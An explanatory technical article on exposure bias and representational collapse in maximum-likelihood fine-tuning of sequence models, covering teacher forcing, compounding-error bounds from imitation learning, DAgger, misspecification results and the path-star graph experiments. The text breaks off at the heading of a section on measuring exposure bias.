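# Exposure bias and representational collapse in maximum-likelihood fine-tuning of sequence models, and their remedies

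## How sequence models are fine-tuned by maximum likelihood

A sequence model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to sequences of symbols, most often text, and can generate new sequences from those probabilities. Large language models are the best-known kind, but many systems for translation, summarisation and image captioning are also sequence models. Developers first pre-train these models on a very large general corpus, then fine-tune them on a smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour. In maximum-likelihood fine-tuning, each update raises the probability that the model gives to a reference output written by a person or another model. For language models, this is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

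Researchers have linked maximum-likelihood fine-tuning to two problems. Exposure bias arises because the model continues correct text during training but has to continue its own text when it is used. Representational collapse is damage to the general-purpose internal features learned in pre-training. Both problems result from what the model receives as input during an update and what the update rewards.

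### Tokens and the chain rule

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Most current vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, a procedure that starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol. Common words become one token and rare words become several. Vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3 (*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, 2026).

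At each position the model outputs a next-token distribution, that is, one probability for every token in the vocabulary, with all of them summing to one. Write $x$ for the input (a question, say, or a sentence to translate) and $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ for an output of $T$ tokens. The length $T$ is also known as the horizon. The probability of the whole output is then a product of next-token probabilities:

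$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)$$

Here $y_{1:t-1}$ stands for all output tokens before position $t$. This chain rule is exact for any distribution over sequences, so modeling one token at a time introduces error only through the network's estimates of the individual factors. To handle outputs of different lengths, developers add an end-of-sequence token to the vocabulary and append it to every training output. Generation stops when the model produces this token.

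### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Pre-training fits these next-token probabilities to general text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes pre-training the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. A "mid-training" stage then continued training with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens that were chosen more carefully. Supervised fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens, roughly 2% of the pre-training figure. The K2-Horizon team ran it last, after reinforcement learning, while Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) places it immediately after mid-training.

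Fine-tuning data consist of pairs, each with an input $x$ and a reference output $y$. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same learning rule as pre-training. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training as the case with an empty prompt. SFT differs only in giving prompt tokens a weight of zero in the loss and output tokens a weight of one, so the prompt serves as context but the model isn't trained to predict it. For conversations with several turns, the loss used to train *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centric models, counts every assistant turn and masks the system instructions, user messages and tool results. This loss is averaged over all counted tokens in an update, so a long answer has more weight than a short one.

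### The likelihood loss

The quantity that training minimises is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model (with parameters $\theta$) gives to the reference:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)$$

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) translates "They are watching." with a French reference of three tokens, "Ils", "regardent" and a full stop. If the model gives these tokens the probabilities in the third column, the loss, using natural logarithms, is as follows.

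| Output tokens in the input | Token to predict | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (start marker only) | Ils | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Ils | regardent | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Ils regardent | . | 0.90 | 0.105 |

The sum is 2.185, which equals $-\log(0.50 \times 0.25 \times 0.90) = -\log 0.1125$. A real system would add a fourth row for the end-of-sequence token. If the model gave every reference token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

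An update changes the weights in the direction that lowers this sum. The network produces one raw score per token, then converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is the predicted distribution minus a vector that has a 1 at the reference token and 0 elsewhere. The score for "regardent" is therefore pushed up with strength 0.75, and every other token's score is pushed down with strength equal to that token's probability. For the full stop, the upward push is only 0.10. The downward push depends only on probability, so "observent", a passable translation, is pushed down as strongly as a nonsensical word of equal probability.

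### What the model receives in training and in generation

The first column of the table holds the opening of the reference at each step, called the gold prefix. It stays the same whatever the model would have written. If the model's most probable second token was "mangent" ("are eating"), training penalizes that but still supplies "regardent" as the input for the third position. This technique is called teacher forcing. Ronald Williams and David Zipser introduced it in 1989 for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a running state along.

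During generation, there is no reference sequence to supply the earlier tokens. The model produces a distribution over the next token, a decoding method picks a token from it, and that token joins the input for the next step. If the method picks "mangent" after "Ils", the third distribution depends on the self-generated prefix "Ils mangent".

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. Sampling draws each token at random from the model's distribution, so two runs can give different outputs. Neither is guaranteed to find the most probable complete output. Suppose a model gives first token A a probability of 0.6 and first token B 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a sequence of probability 0.24, while the best sequence starting with B has probability 0.36. Checking every sequence is infeasible because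 a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ different ten-word outputs. Beam search is the usual compromise. At each step, it extends the partial outputs it has kept and keeps the $k$ most probable results. With $k = 2$, it would find the better sequence in this example, using about $k$ times the computation of greedy decoding.

Teacher forcing is appealing largely because it is fast. Today's language models are transformers, networks in which each position draws on other positions through a mechanism called attention. A mask blocks attention to later positions, so the prediction at position $t$ cannot use token $t$ or anything after it. Because the whole reference exists before training starts, the network can score all positions in a single parallel pass. By contrast, *Lossless Acceleration for Seq2seq Generation with Aggressive Decoding* (2022) notes that ordinary decoding of $m$ tokens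 takes $m$ sequential steps, because each step needs the token from the step before. K2-Horizon's pre-training sequences have 8,192 tokens. One pass yields a training signal at practically every position in such a sequence, whereas generating a text of the same length would take thousands of sequential passes. Any training method that lets the model write its own prefixes needs at least some of these sequential passes.

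### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose that, after "Ils", half of the reference translations continue with "regardent" and half with "observent", while the model assigns these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With the data as $P$ and the model as $Q$, the divergence is $0.5 \log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.368, so the divergence is not symmetric. Researchers who want a symmetric measure often add the divergences in both directions.

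Maximum-likelihood training minimises the first of these, the forward KL divergence from the data to the model. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves this for both pre-training and SFT. The cross-entropy equals the forward KL divergence plus the entropy of the data, which no update can change. In the example, the expected loss is 1.204, of which 0.693 is entropy and 0.511 is divergence.

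The direction of the divergence affects what kind of model results. The forward divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a token that occurs in the data, so the model has to keep some probability on everything in the training set. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as mass-covering behaviour. The reverse divergence, from the model to the data, weights each term by the model's probability. It gives the largest penalty to outputs that the model often produces and the data rarely contain, and only a small penalty for leaving out some of the data's variety.

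The forward divergence over whole sequences is a sum of one term per position, each averaged over prefixes from the data. If all these terms were zero, the model's own sampled prefixes would follow the same distribution as the reference prefixes, and the difference between training and generation would do no harm. In practice, a model never fits its data that well, and the loss does not directly measure how the model behaves after prefixes absent from the data.

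### Hidden representations and probes

The network computes a long vector of numbers at each position and each layer before it produces the next-token distribution. This vector is called the hidden representation, or simply the representation, of the text up to that point. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers, and the vector has 6,144 entries at each one. A final matrix turns the last layer's vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

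A toy model might have representations with two entries. "The soup was delicious" gives $(0.9, 0.4)$, "The soup was awful" gives $(-0.7, 0.5)$ and "The soup is delicious" gives $(0.8, -0.6)$. The first entry tracks whether the remark is favourable and the second tracks tense. The model learned these roles because they helped it predict text. Real networks usually spread such information over many entries.

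A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a network's representations while the network stays frozen. In the toy model, a probe can detect tense just by checking whether the second entry is above zero. High accuracy means that the representation holds the information in a form that a simple rule can read. When accuracy is low, the information may be missing or stored in a more complex form.

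### The two failures

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model on gold prefixes and having it generate from its own, together with the resulting loss of quality. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named it in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, describing a model "only exposed to the training data distribution, instead of its own predictions". Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) had already described the mismatch, without using that name, in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They worried that one wrong token could put the model into a state unlike any it met in training, making its next choice more likely to be wrong too. Theory puts bounds on how fast such errors can grow with the length of the sequence. Both groups worked with recurrent networks, but the argument has carried over to current language models.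 In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model which gets the correct token back after every mistake has no chance to learn how to recover from one. The mismatch follows from the training procedure and is not in dispute, but how much it reduces quality is an empirical question.

Representational collapse is the degradation, during fine-tuning, of pre-trained representations that were useful for many tasks. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) introduced this sense of the term in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*. They describe a wide range of information shrinking to the smaller set needed for the immediate task, and they test for the loss with probes. If someone fine-tuned the toy model only to tell favourable remarks from unfavourable ones, the second entry might drift to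 zero for every sentence. The model would do its new job well, but a probe for tense would fail. Other authors use the term for a geometric change. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, use it for hidden states that crowd into fewer directions, and *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) applies it to hidden states that become nearly identical in the first steps of pre-training. Crowding and loss of information can occur together, but vectors that occupy few directions may still support accurate probes.

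Exposure bias and representational collapse both involve the same training step. An update runs the network on a prefix of the reference text, compares the predicted distribution with the next reference token, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The step uses no prefixes the model generated itself, so it does not directly correct the model's behaviour after them. The loss also has no term for the representations, so any feature that does not help predict the reference tokens is free to change. The two problems can occur separately. A classifier that outputs a single label cannot suffer from exposure bias because it has no earlier output to continue, but fine-tuning may still collapse its representations. A translation model trained from random weights has no pre-trained representations to lose, but it can still suffer from exposure bias because it continues its own output.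 A pre-trained language model fine-tuned to write long answers can suffer from both, and it uses the same weights to produce its representations and its continuations.

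## Why errors can grow when a model continues its own output

Robotics researchers had a mathematical account of compounding errors several years before Bengio and colleagues described the problem for sequence models, and the same mathematics applies to text. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying recorded demonstrations. If it steers a car slightly off the demonstrated path, it receives camera images unlike any in its training data and may steer worse in response.

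### Text generation as imitation learning

At each step, an imitation learner is in some state and picks an action, which helps determine the next state. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The expert is whoever provided the demonstrations. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) treat a language model as such a policy in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

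| Imitation learning | Text generation |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the output tokens so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Move to the next state | Adding the token to the prefix |
| Policy | The model's next-token distribution |
| Expert | The source of the reference outputs |
| Demonstration | One reference output |

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in every state the expert visited. Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning where each state is a prefix of the reference sequence and the action is the next token in that sequence. With logarithmic loss, the training objective is the cross-entropy loss.

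Text generation differs from driving in two ways. First, the current prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next state, whereas a car's next position also depends on the road and the tyres. Second, the state includes the whole history, so a wrong token stays in the input until the output ends. A car can return to its original path, but a model can recover only by continuing well from the flawed prefix, for instance by correcting the mistake in the next sentence.

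### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound for behaviour cloning that grows with the square of the horizon. Let every step cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong token and 0 for a right one. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps, and $\pi^*$ for the expert. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the model picks a different token from the expert on a gold prefix, averaged over the steps. Then

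$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

The derivation is short if the expert is deterministic, meaning that it has exactly one choice for each prefix. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error probability at step $t$, so that the $\varepsilon_t$ add up to $T\varepsilon$. Until the model's first slip, its own prefix is identical to the gold prefix. The chance that the first slip comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on there are $T - t + 1$ steps, counting the slip itself, and each can cost at most 1 more than it would have cost the expert. The total extra cost is at most

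$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2 \varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the model can make an error, and the other from the number of steps that error can affect. The derivation assumes the worst case at every step after an error, because performance on gold prefixes doesn't guarantee anything about performance on prefixes that contain errors.

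Low training loss guarantees a small $\varepsilon$, at least on the training distribution. If a model gives the reference token probability $p$ and samples its output, it chooses a different token with probability $1 - p$. This is never more than $-\log p$, the loss at that position.

Consider two models that each have an error probability of 0.01 at every step on gold prefixes. The first recovers from every slip, so it is just as accurate afterwards as before. Over 20 tokens it makes $20 \times 0.01 = 0.2$ errors on average. The second never recovers: after its first slip, all its later tokens are wrong. Its token at step $t$ is right only if all $t$ choices so far were right, so the expected number of errors is

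$$\sum_{t=1}^{20} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 1.97$$

| Horizon $T$ | Expected errors, full recovery | Expected errors, no recovery | Bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.97 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.23 | 16 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 200 | 2 | 114.3 | 400 |

The second model makes nearly four times as many errors in 40 tokens as in 20. Growth slows at longer lengths because a model cannot make more than $T$ errors in $T$ tokens, which is also why the bound is useless at 200 tokens. Both models would have the same error rate when evaluated on gold prefixes, so the difference would show only when they continue their own output.

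No tighter bound holds without further assumptions. Suppose the second model has a 0.2 chance of slipping at the first step and none at later steps on gold prefixes. Its average error over the 20 steps is still 0.01. But it has a 0.2 chance of getting all 20 tokens wrong, so it makes 4 errors in expectation, exactly $T^2\varepsilon$. Ross and Bagnell's example has a total cost of $(1 - \varepsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$, which is also 4 if the expert makes no errors.

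A game in the lecture notes *COMS 6998-4 Fall 2017* (2017) shows how one mistake can make the rest of a sequence wrong even when the learner knows the rule. In each round, the learner sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses a button marked 0 or 1. In the first round, the correct button matches the picture. After that, the correct button is 0 if the picture matches the previous correct answer and 1 if it does not. A learner that presses one wrong button and then applies the rule to its own last answer will be wrong in every later round until a second mistake cancels the first.

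Kääriäinen had analysed a sequence-prediction problem with this kind of behaviour in 2006. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give his formula for the expected number of mistakes:

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

This equals the expected number of steps at which the learner has made an odd number of slips so far. For 20 steps and an error rate of 0.01, it is 1.86, slightly less than the 1.97 for the model that never recovers.

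### DAgger and recoverability

Ross and colleagues proposed training the learner on the states that it reaches itself. Their algorithm, Dataset Aggregation or DAgger, works as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

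At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. In one variant, the expert also takes some of the steps during data collection, and its share shrinks each round. This keeps an early, poor policy from filling the dataset with states that a better one would never reach. Having the expert act only in the first round often worked best.

The guarantee for DAgger depends on recoverability. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost that can result from taking one wrong action and then letting the expert finish the task. If a policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon'$ on its own states, then

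$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon'$$

The proof starts with the expert in control for all $T$ steps, then gives the learner the first step, then the first two, and so on until the learner controls every step. Each handover changes one action, after which the expert still finishes the task. It adds at most $u$ to the cost, and only when the learner disagrees with the expert. Adding up the $T$ handovers gives the bound $uT\varepsilon'$ on the added cost.

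With 20 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the extra cost is at most 0.2 if $u = 1$ and at most 0.6 if $u = 3$. If a single wrong action can ruin the whole task even when the expert takes over afterwards, $u$ is 20 and the bound is 4, the same as for behaviour cloning.

Recoverability describes how well the expert could recover from a mistake, and a cloned model may recover far less well. In the no-recovery example above, an expert taking over might correct the mistake at the next token, but the model keeps failing because its training data never showed such a correction. DAgger supplies the missing examples, but it needs an expert who can respond to the learner's states. Those states may also be harder than the expert's, in which case $\varepsilon'$ will be larger than $\varepsilon$. For language models, a stronger model can act as the expert and correct the prefixes that the learner writes.

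Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games with simple linear learners. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the learners copied a person's steering on a track that the kart could fall off. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more demonstration laps, because most of the laps were very similar and did not help the learner recover from mistakes. With DAgger, which collected one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

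In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there. With DAgger, the player met these situations during training and learned to get out of them. In handwriting recognition, which is closer to text generation, DAgger was competitive with the best systems of the time while predicting the letters in a single greedy pass.

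### What the log loss changes

These results suggested that the total error of behaviour cloning grows quadratically with sequence length, and that interaction with the expert is the way to avoid this. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this conclusion overstates the problem in some important cases. The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ takes the per-step error $\varepsilon$ as given, but a developer also needs to know how small $\varepsilon$ becomes after training on $n$ sequences.

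Let $\Pi$ be the model class, the set of models that training can choose from, and $|\Pi|$ its size. (The theory extends to infinite classes.) The older analysis puts the per-step error at about $\log|\Pi|/n$, which makes the extra cost about $T^2 \log|\Pi|/n$. Doubling the length $T$ without increasing this extra cost would take four times as many training sequences.

Foster and colleagues instead look at whole sequences. Minimising the log loss is maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution over complete outputs, and statisticians know how quickly such estimates improve. The result uses the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions:

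$$D^2(P, Q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2$$

The squared distance between two distributions is 0 when they are equal and 2 when they have no outputs in common. If the class $\Pi$ contains the expert, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the squared distance between the model and the expert is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. This bound does not include the sequence length.

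For a deterministic expert, the model's average score falls below the expert's by at most $4R$ times this squared distance, where $R$ is the highest total score a sequence can earn. If each token can earn up to one point, $R$ equals the sequence length $T$, so the bound grows linearly with length. If a grader gives the whole output a single mark of up to one point, such as right or wrong for a proof, then $R = 1$ and the bound does not depend on length.

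The main step of the proof concerns the probability that the model and the expert disagree anywhere in the sequence. This probability is the same whether the expert or the model writes the prefix, because the prefixes are identical up to the first disagreement.

Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds, and a slip can still ruin every later token. The improvement comes from making slips rarer. When the chance of a slip anywhere in a sequence is small, it is roughly $T\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the per-step error. This chance falls in proportion to $\log|\Pi|/n$, so $\varepsilon$ falls in proportion to $\log|\Pi|/(nT)$. Substituting this into $T^2\varepsilon$ leaves one factor of $T$.

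Here, the policy class must contain the expert, and its complexity $\log|\Pi|$ must not grow with the sequence length $T$. A transformer helps with the second condition because it shares parameters across positions. If a policy has separate parameters for each step, its complexity grows with $T$, and the error again grows quadratically. In that case, DAgger can reduce the growth to linear if the expert can recover from mistakes with little added loss.

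Foster and colleagues prove that, when parameters are shared, no interactive method can beat log-loss behaviour cloning for every model class, even if a wrong action loses only one point. Interaction can still help, as in a two-step task they constructed where the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but an easily learned second move repairs any mistake. DAgger solves this task after a handful of episodes, while learning from demonstrations alone takes more episodes the more complex the first move is.

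Most text does not come from a deterministic expert. People continue the same sentence in different ways, so the expert is stochastic and the model has to learn a distribution. Ignoring constants, the bound on the extra cost becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + R \log n \cdot \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices change the final score. It is zero for a deterministic expert and at most $R^2$ for any expert. The first term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times the data. If every token earns up to one point, the required number of sequences can again grow with $T^2$. A matching lower bound shows that no method can avoid this in the worst case, even if it consults the expert during training.

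The worst case occurs only when single choices can greatly change the expected final score. If no choice can change it by more than a fixed amount, $\sigma^2$ grows only in proportion to $T$, and so does the required number of sequences. The table gives the growth for behaviour cloning with the log loss when each token can add up to one point to the score and the class contains the expert.

| Expert | Parameters | Effect of a single choice | Sequences needed for a fixed extra cost |
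|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Shared | Any | Grow with $T$ |
| Deterministic | Separate for each step | Any | Grow with $T^2$ |
| Stochastic | Shared | Any | Grow with $T^2$ in the worst case |
| Stochastic | Shared | Limited | Grow with $T$ |

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained neural networks as experts, then trained new networks with the same architecture to imitate them, so that the imitators could represent the expert's policy. They scaled the scores so that longer episodes could not earn more. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow significantly with episode length.

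On the one text-like task, the model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. The result was less favourable, as the gap to the expert grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since longer bracket sequences require a more complex expert. A complexity measure based on the expert network's weights did rise with length, which fits the theory but doesn't rule out other causes. The result also shows that sharing parameters is not enough to keep the gap from growing if longer outputs are harder to model.

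### When no available model matches the expert

The weakest assumption for language is that the class contains the expert. No existing network reproduces the distribution of human text exactly, and a small model trained on a large model's outputs may not have the capacity to match it. Statisticians call this misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues asked how close training then gets to the best model in the class. They look for guarantees of the form

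$$D^2(\text{trained model}, \text{expert}) \le C \cdot D^2(\text{best model in class}, \text{expert}) + \text{sampling error}$$

The sampling error vanishes as the data grow, but the approximation factor $C$ remains. If $C$ grows with the output length $T$, longer outputs get worse even with unlimited data and a good model in the class.

For example, suppose training with the log loss could produce either of two models, and each prompt has one right answer.

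- Model A is perfect except on one prompt in 10,000. There, it gives each right token a probability of only 0.1. Its average loss is $0.0001 \times 2.303 = 0.00023$ per token.
- Model B gives every right token a probability of 0.9998 on all prompts. Its average loss is 0.00020 per token.

Training selects model B because its loss is lower. For answers of 1,000 tokens, model A makes no errors on at least 99.99% of prompts, but model B makes none on only 82%. At 10,000 tokens, model B's share falls to 14%, because its small risk of error at each token accumulates over the answer. The log loss penalizes model A heavily for all the tokens in a few bad answers, although each of those answers counts as only one failure.

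Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the approximation factor of the log loss is about $T \log W$. The constant $W$ is an upper bound on the ratio of a token's probability under the expert to its probability under any model in the class, and is 10 in the example. Without such a bound, the factor can be infinite. Their results for different methods are as follows.

| Method | Approximation factor | Practical limits |
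|---|---|---|
| $\rho$-estimator | Constant | Needs a difficult search over pairs of models |
| Log loss | About $T \log W$ | None beyond ordinary training |
| Log loss with smoothing | About $T$, up to logarithms | Needs the expert's token probabilities |
| Any objective that adds up per-token losses | At least proportional to $T$ in the worst case | Holds even with unlimited data |

The $\rho$-estimator compares the probabilities that two models give to entire sequences, using a bounded function instead of the logarithm so that a few very bad sequences cannot dominate the result. The estimator shows that the training data contain enough information to avoid error amplification, but nobody can run it efficiently on a large class of networks. Smoothing mixes a little of the expert's probability into the model's before taking the logarithm, which is possible when the expert is a model with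 known probabilities. Both log-loss methods also need an extra cross-validation step for their guarantees to hold with high probability.

The last row is what Rohatgi and colleagues call the next-token prediction barrier. It applies to any method that fits the steps one after another, including some that consult the expert interactively. The theorem shows that no change to the per-token loss can remove the problem in every case. Its proof uses a class with separate parameters for each step, in which the best model's squared distance from the expert is only $2^{-T}$, so it doesn't show that a transformer trained on ordinary text must lose a factor of $T$.

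An algorithm that doesn't use per-token losses might do better, but only to a point. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Rohatgi and colleagues show that for a simple class of linear sequence models, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, or to anything that grows more slowly than every power of $T$. Their result doesn't rule out a factor that grows with, say, the square root of $T$. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, they can reduce the factor to about $T/K$ by learning blocks of $K$ tokens jointly, but the computation required rises steeply with $K$.

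### The $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ argument

Public debate about language models often relies on a much simpler calculation. If a model gets each token wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, it writes $T$ tokens without a mistake with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 200$, the chance of at least one mistake is about 87%. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) traces versions of this argument to Yann LeCun's lectures and other work, and gives a formal version.

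The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't depend on exposure bias. Until the first error, the self-generated prefix is the same as the gold prefix, so a model that received the gold prefix at all 200 positions would have the same 87% chance of making at least one error. Error accumulation concerns what happens after the first error. The two models in the first table above have identical values of $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, yet over 200 tokens one makes 2 errors on average and the other makes 114.

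Using one average error rate for all prompts also implicitly assumes independence. For a single prompt, the chain rule gives the chance of a perfect answer as the product of the success probabilities at each step, without assuming independence. Across prompts, however, errors may cluster. If half of the prompts have an error rate of zero and the other half have a rate of 0.02, the average is still 0.01, but 51% of 200-token answers will be free of errors, compared with 13% if every prompt had a rate of 0.01.

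Bachmann and Nagarajan's formal version assumes that each prompt has only one correct response. This suits tasks such as copying a string. In open-ended writing, two good answers to the same question are rarely identical for 200 tokens, so the chance of matching a particular reference has little to do with quality. In the earlier translation example, "observent" would count as an error even though it is a passable choice.

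The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. If a model corrects 90% of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.001 per token, and the chance of at least one in 200 tokens falls from 87% to 18%. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a separate procedure could check the output, back up and try again, provided that the model's next-token predictions are already accurate. How well models recover without such a procedure has to be measured.

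### When gold prefixes spoil the learning itself

Bachmann and Nagarajan are mainly concerned with a different failure, in which teacher forcing prevents the model from learning accurate predictions in the first place. They demonstrate it with a path-finding task on "path-star" graphs, in which several separate paths lead away from a central start node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the start and a goal, which is the end of one path. The model has to write out the path from start to goal.

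In a graph with the connections 9→4, 7→5, 3→9, 8→2, 7→3 and 5→8, the correct path from start 7 to goal 4 is 7, 3, 9, 4. The only difficult choice is the first step, where both 3 and 5 are possible. Working backwards from the goal is easy, because only 9 leads to 4, only 3 leads to 9, and only 7 leads to 3.

Teacher forcing fails in two stages. In the first, the gold prefix reveals most of the answer. Once the input contains 3, the model can find 9 by looking up the connection that starts at 3, and then find 4 in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The model learns the lookup quickly, and after that the later tokens have almost no loss and contribute almost nothing to the updates.

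The node after the start is then the only source of information about the real task. To predict it, the model has to trace the whole path backwards internally before writing anything. A partly correct procedure doesn't help, because one wrong step leads to an unrelated node. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the model would have to find the one right combination among 100,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

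Three models were trained on 200,000 graphs of each shape: a small transformer and a Mamba model (a recurrent design), both from random weights, and the pre-trained GPT-2 Large. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs but different node labels. All three models did little better than picking a path at random, and sometimes worse. The results for GPT-2 Large also include two alternative training methods.

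| Paths from the start | Nodes per path, including the start | Random choice | Teacher forcing | Reversed answer | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Further tests support the two-stage explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan put a randomly chosen neighbour of the start into the prefix, the models followed that path to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was the graph with 20 paths, where the models struggled to fit even the training data. When they trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the node after the start, it again performed at chance. The later tokens could have provided the information needed to learn the task, but the shortcut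 had made them useless for this.

Exposure bias cannot explain this failure. The model makes its decisive mistake right after the start node, which is the same in every answer to a given prompt, so the gold and self-generated prefixes are still identical at that point. Errors do not build up afterwards either. Given the correct first step, the small transformer completed even 40-node paths with high accuracy. Checking and backtracking would not fix the problem, because the model has not learned to pick the right path.

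The failure is also compatible with Foster and colleagues' guarantee, which requires enough data to rule out models that merely memorise, as well as a model class that contains the right procedure. On most of the graphs, the models reached perfect accuracy on the training data, so they must have memorised the node after the start in each example.

The reversed answers in the table run from the goal back to the start. Every step is then a simple lookup, and GPT-2 Large learned the task almost perfectly. This shows that the network can represent the solution and that ordinary training can find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan compare reversing the answers to training on intermediate reasoning steps, in which the model writes down the easy parts before the hard one. But this requires knowing a suitable order in advance, and for a task such as writing a story, that order is unclear.

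Teacherless training does not require such knowledge. It replaces every reference token in the input with the same dummy token, so the model has to predict the whole answer from the prompt alone and cannot use the shortcut. During training, accuracy rose first for the nodes near the goal and then for earlier ones, which suggests that the model learned the backward solution by itself.

This fix is only partial. GPT-2 Large failed completely on the graphs with 20 paths or 20 nodes per path, and the two models trained from random weights failed on almost every graph. In a separate test on three-digit addition, teacherless training needed fewer examples than teacher forcing but more than training on reversed digits.

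Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that similar trouble arises wherever an early token depends on a plan for later ones, as in a novel whose writer must know the twist before introducing the characters. They did not test models larger than GPT-2 Large. They also note that a model that saw similar tasks with step-by-step solutions during pre-training might learn path-star graphs without difficulty.

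## How large exposure bias is when measured

The theory allows for anything from models that recover from every mistake to models that never recover. To test real models, researchers run the same model on gold prefixes and on prefixes it generated, then compare what it predicts next. Published estimates of the extra error range from about 1% to about 70%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

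### Swapping gold prefixes for the model's own

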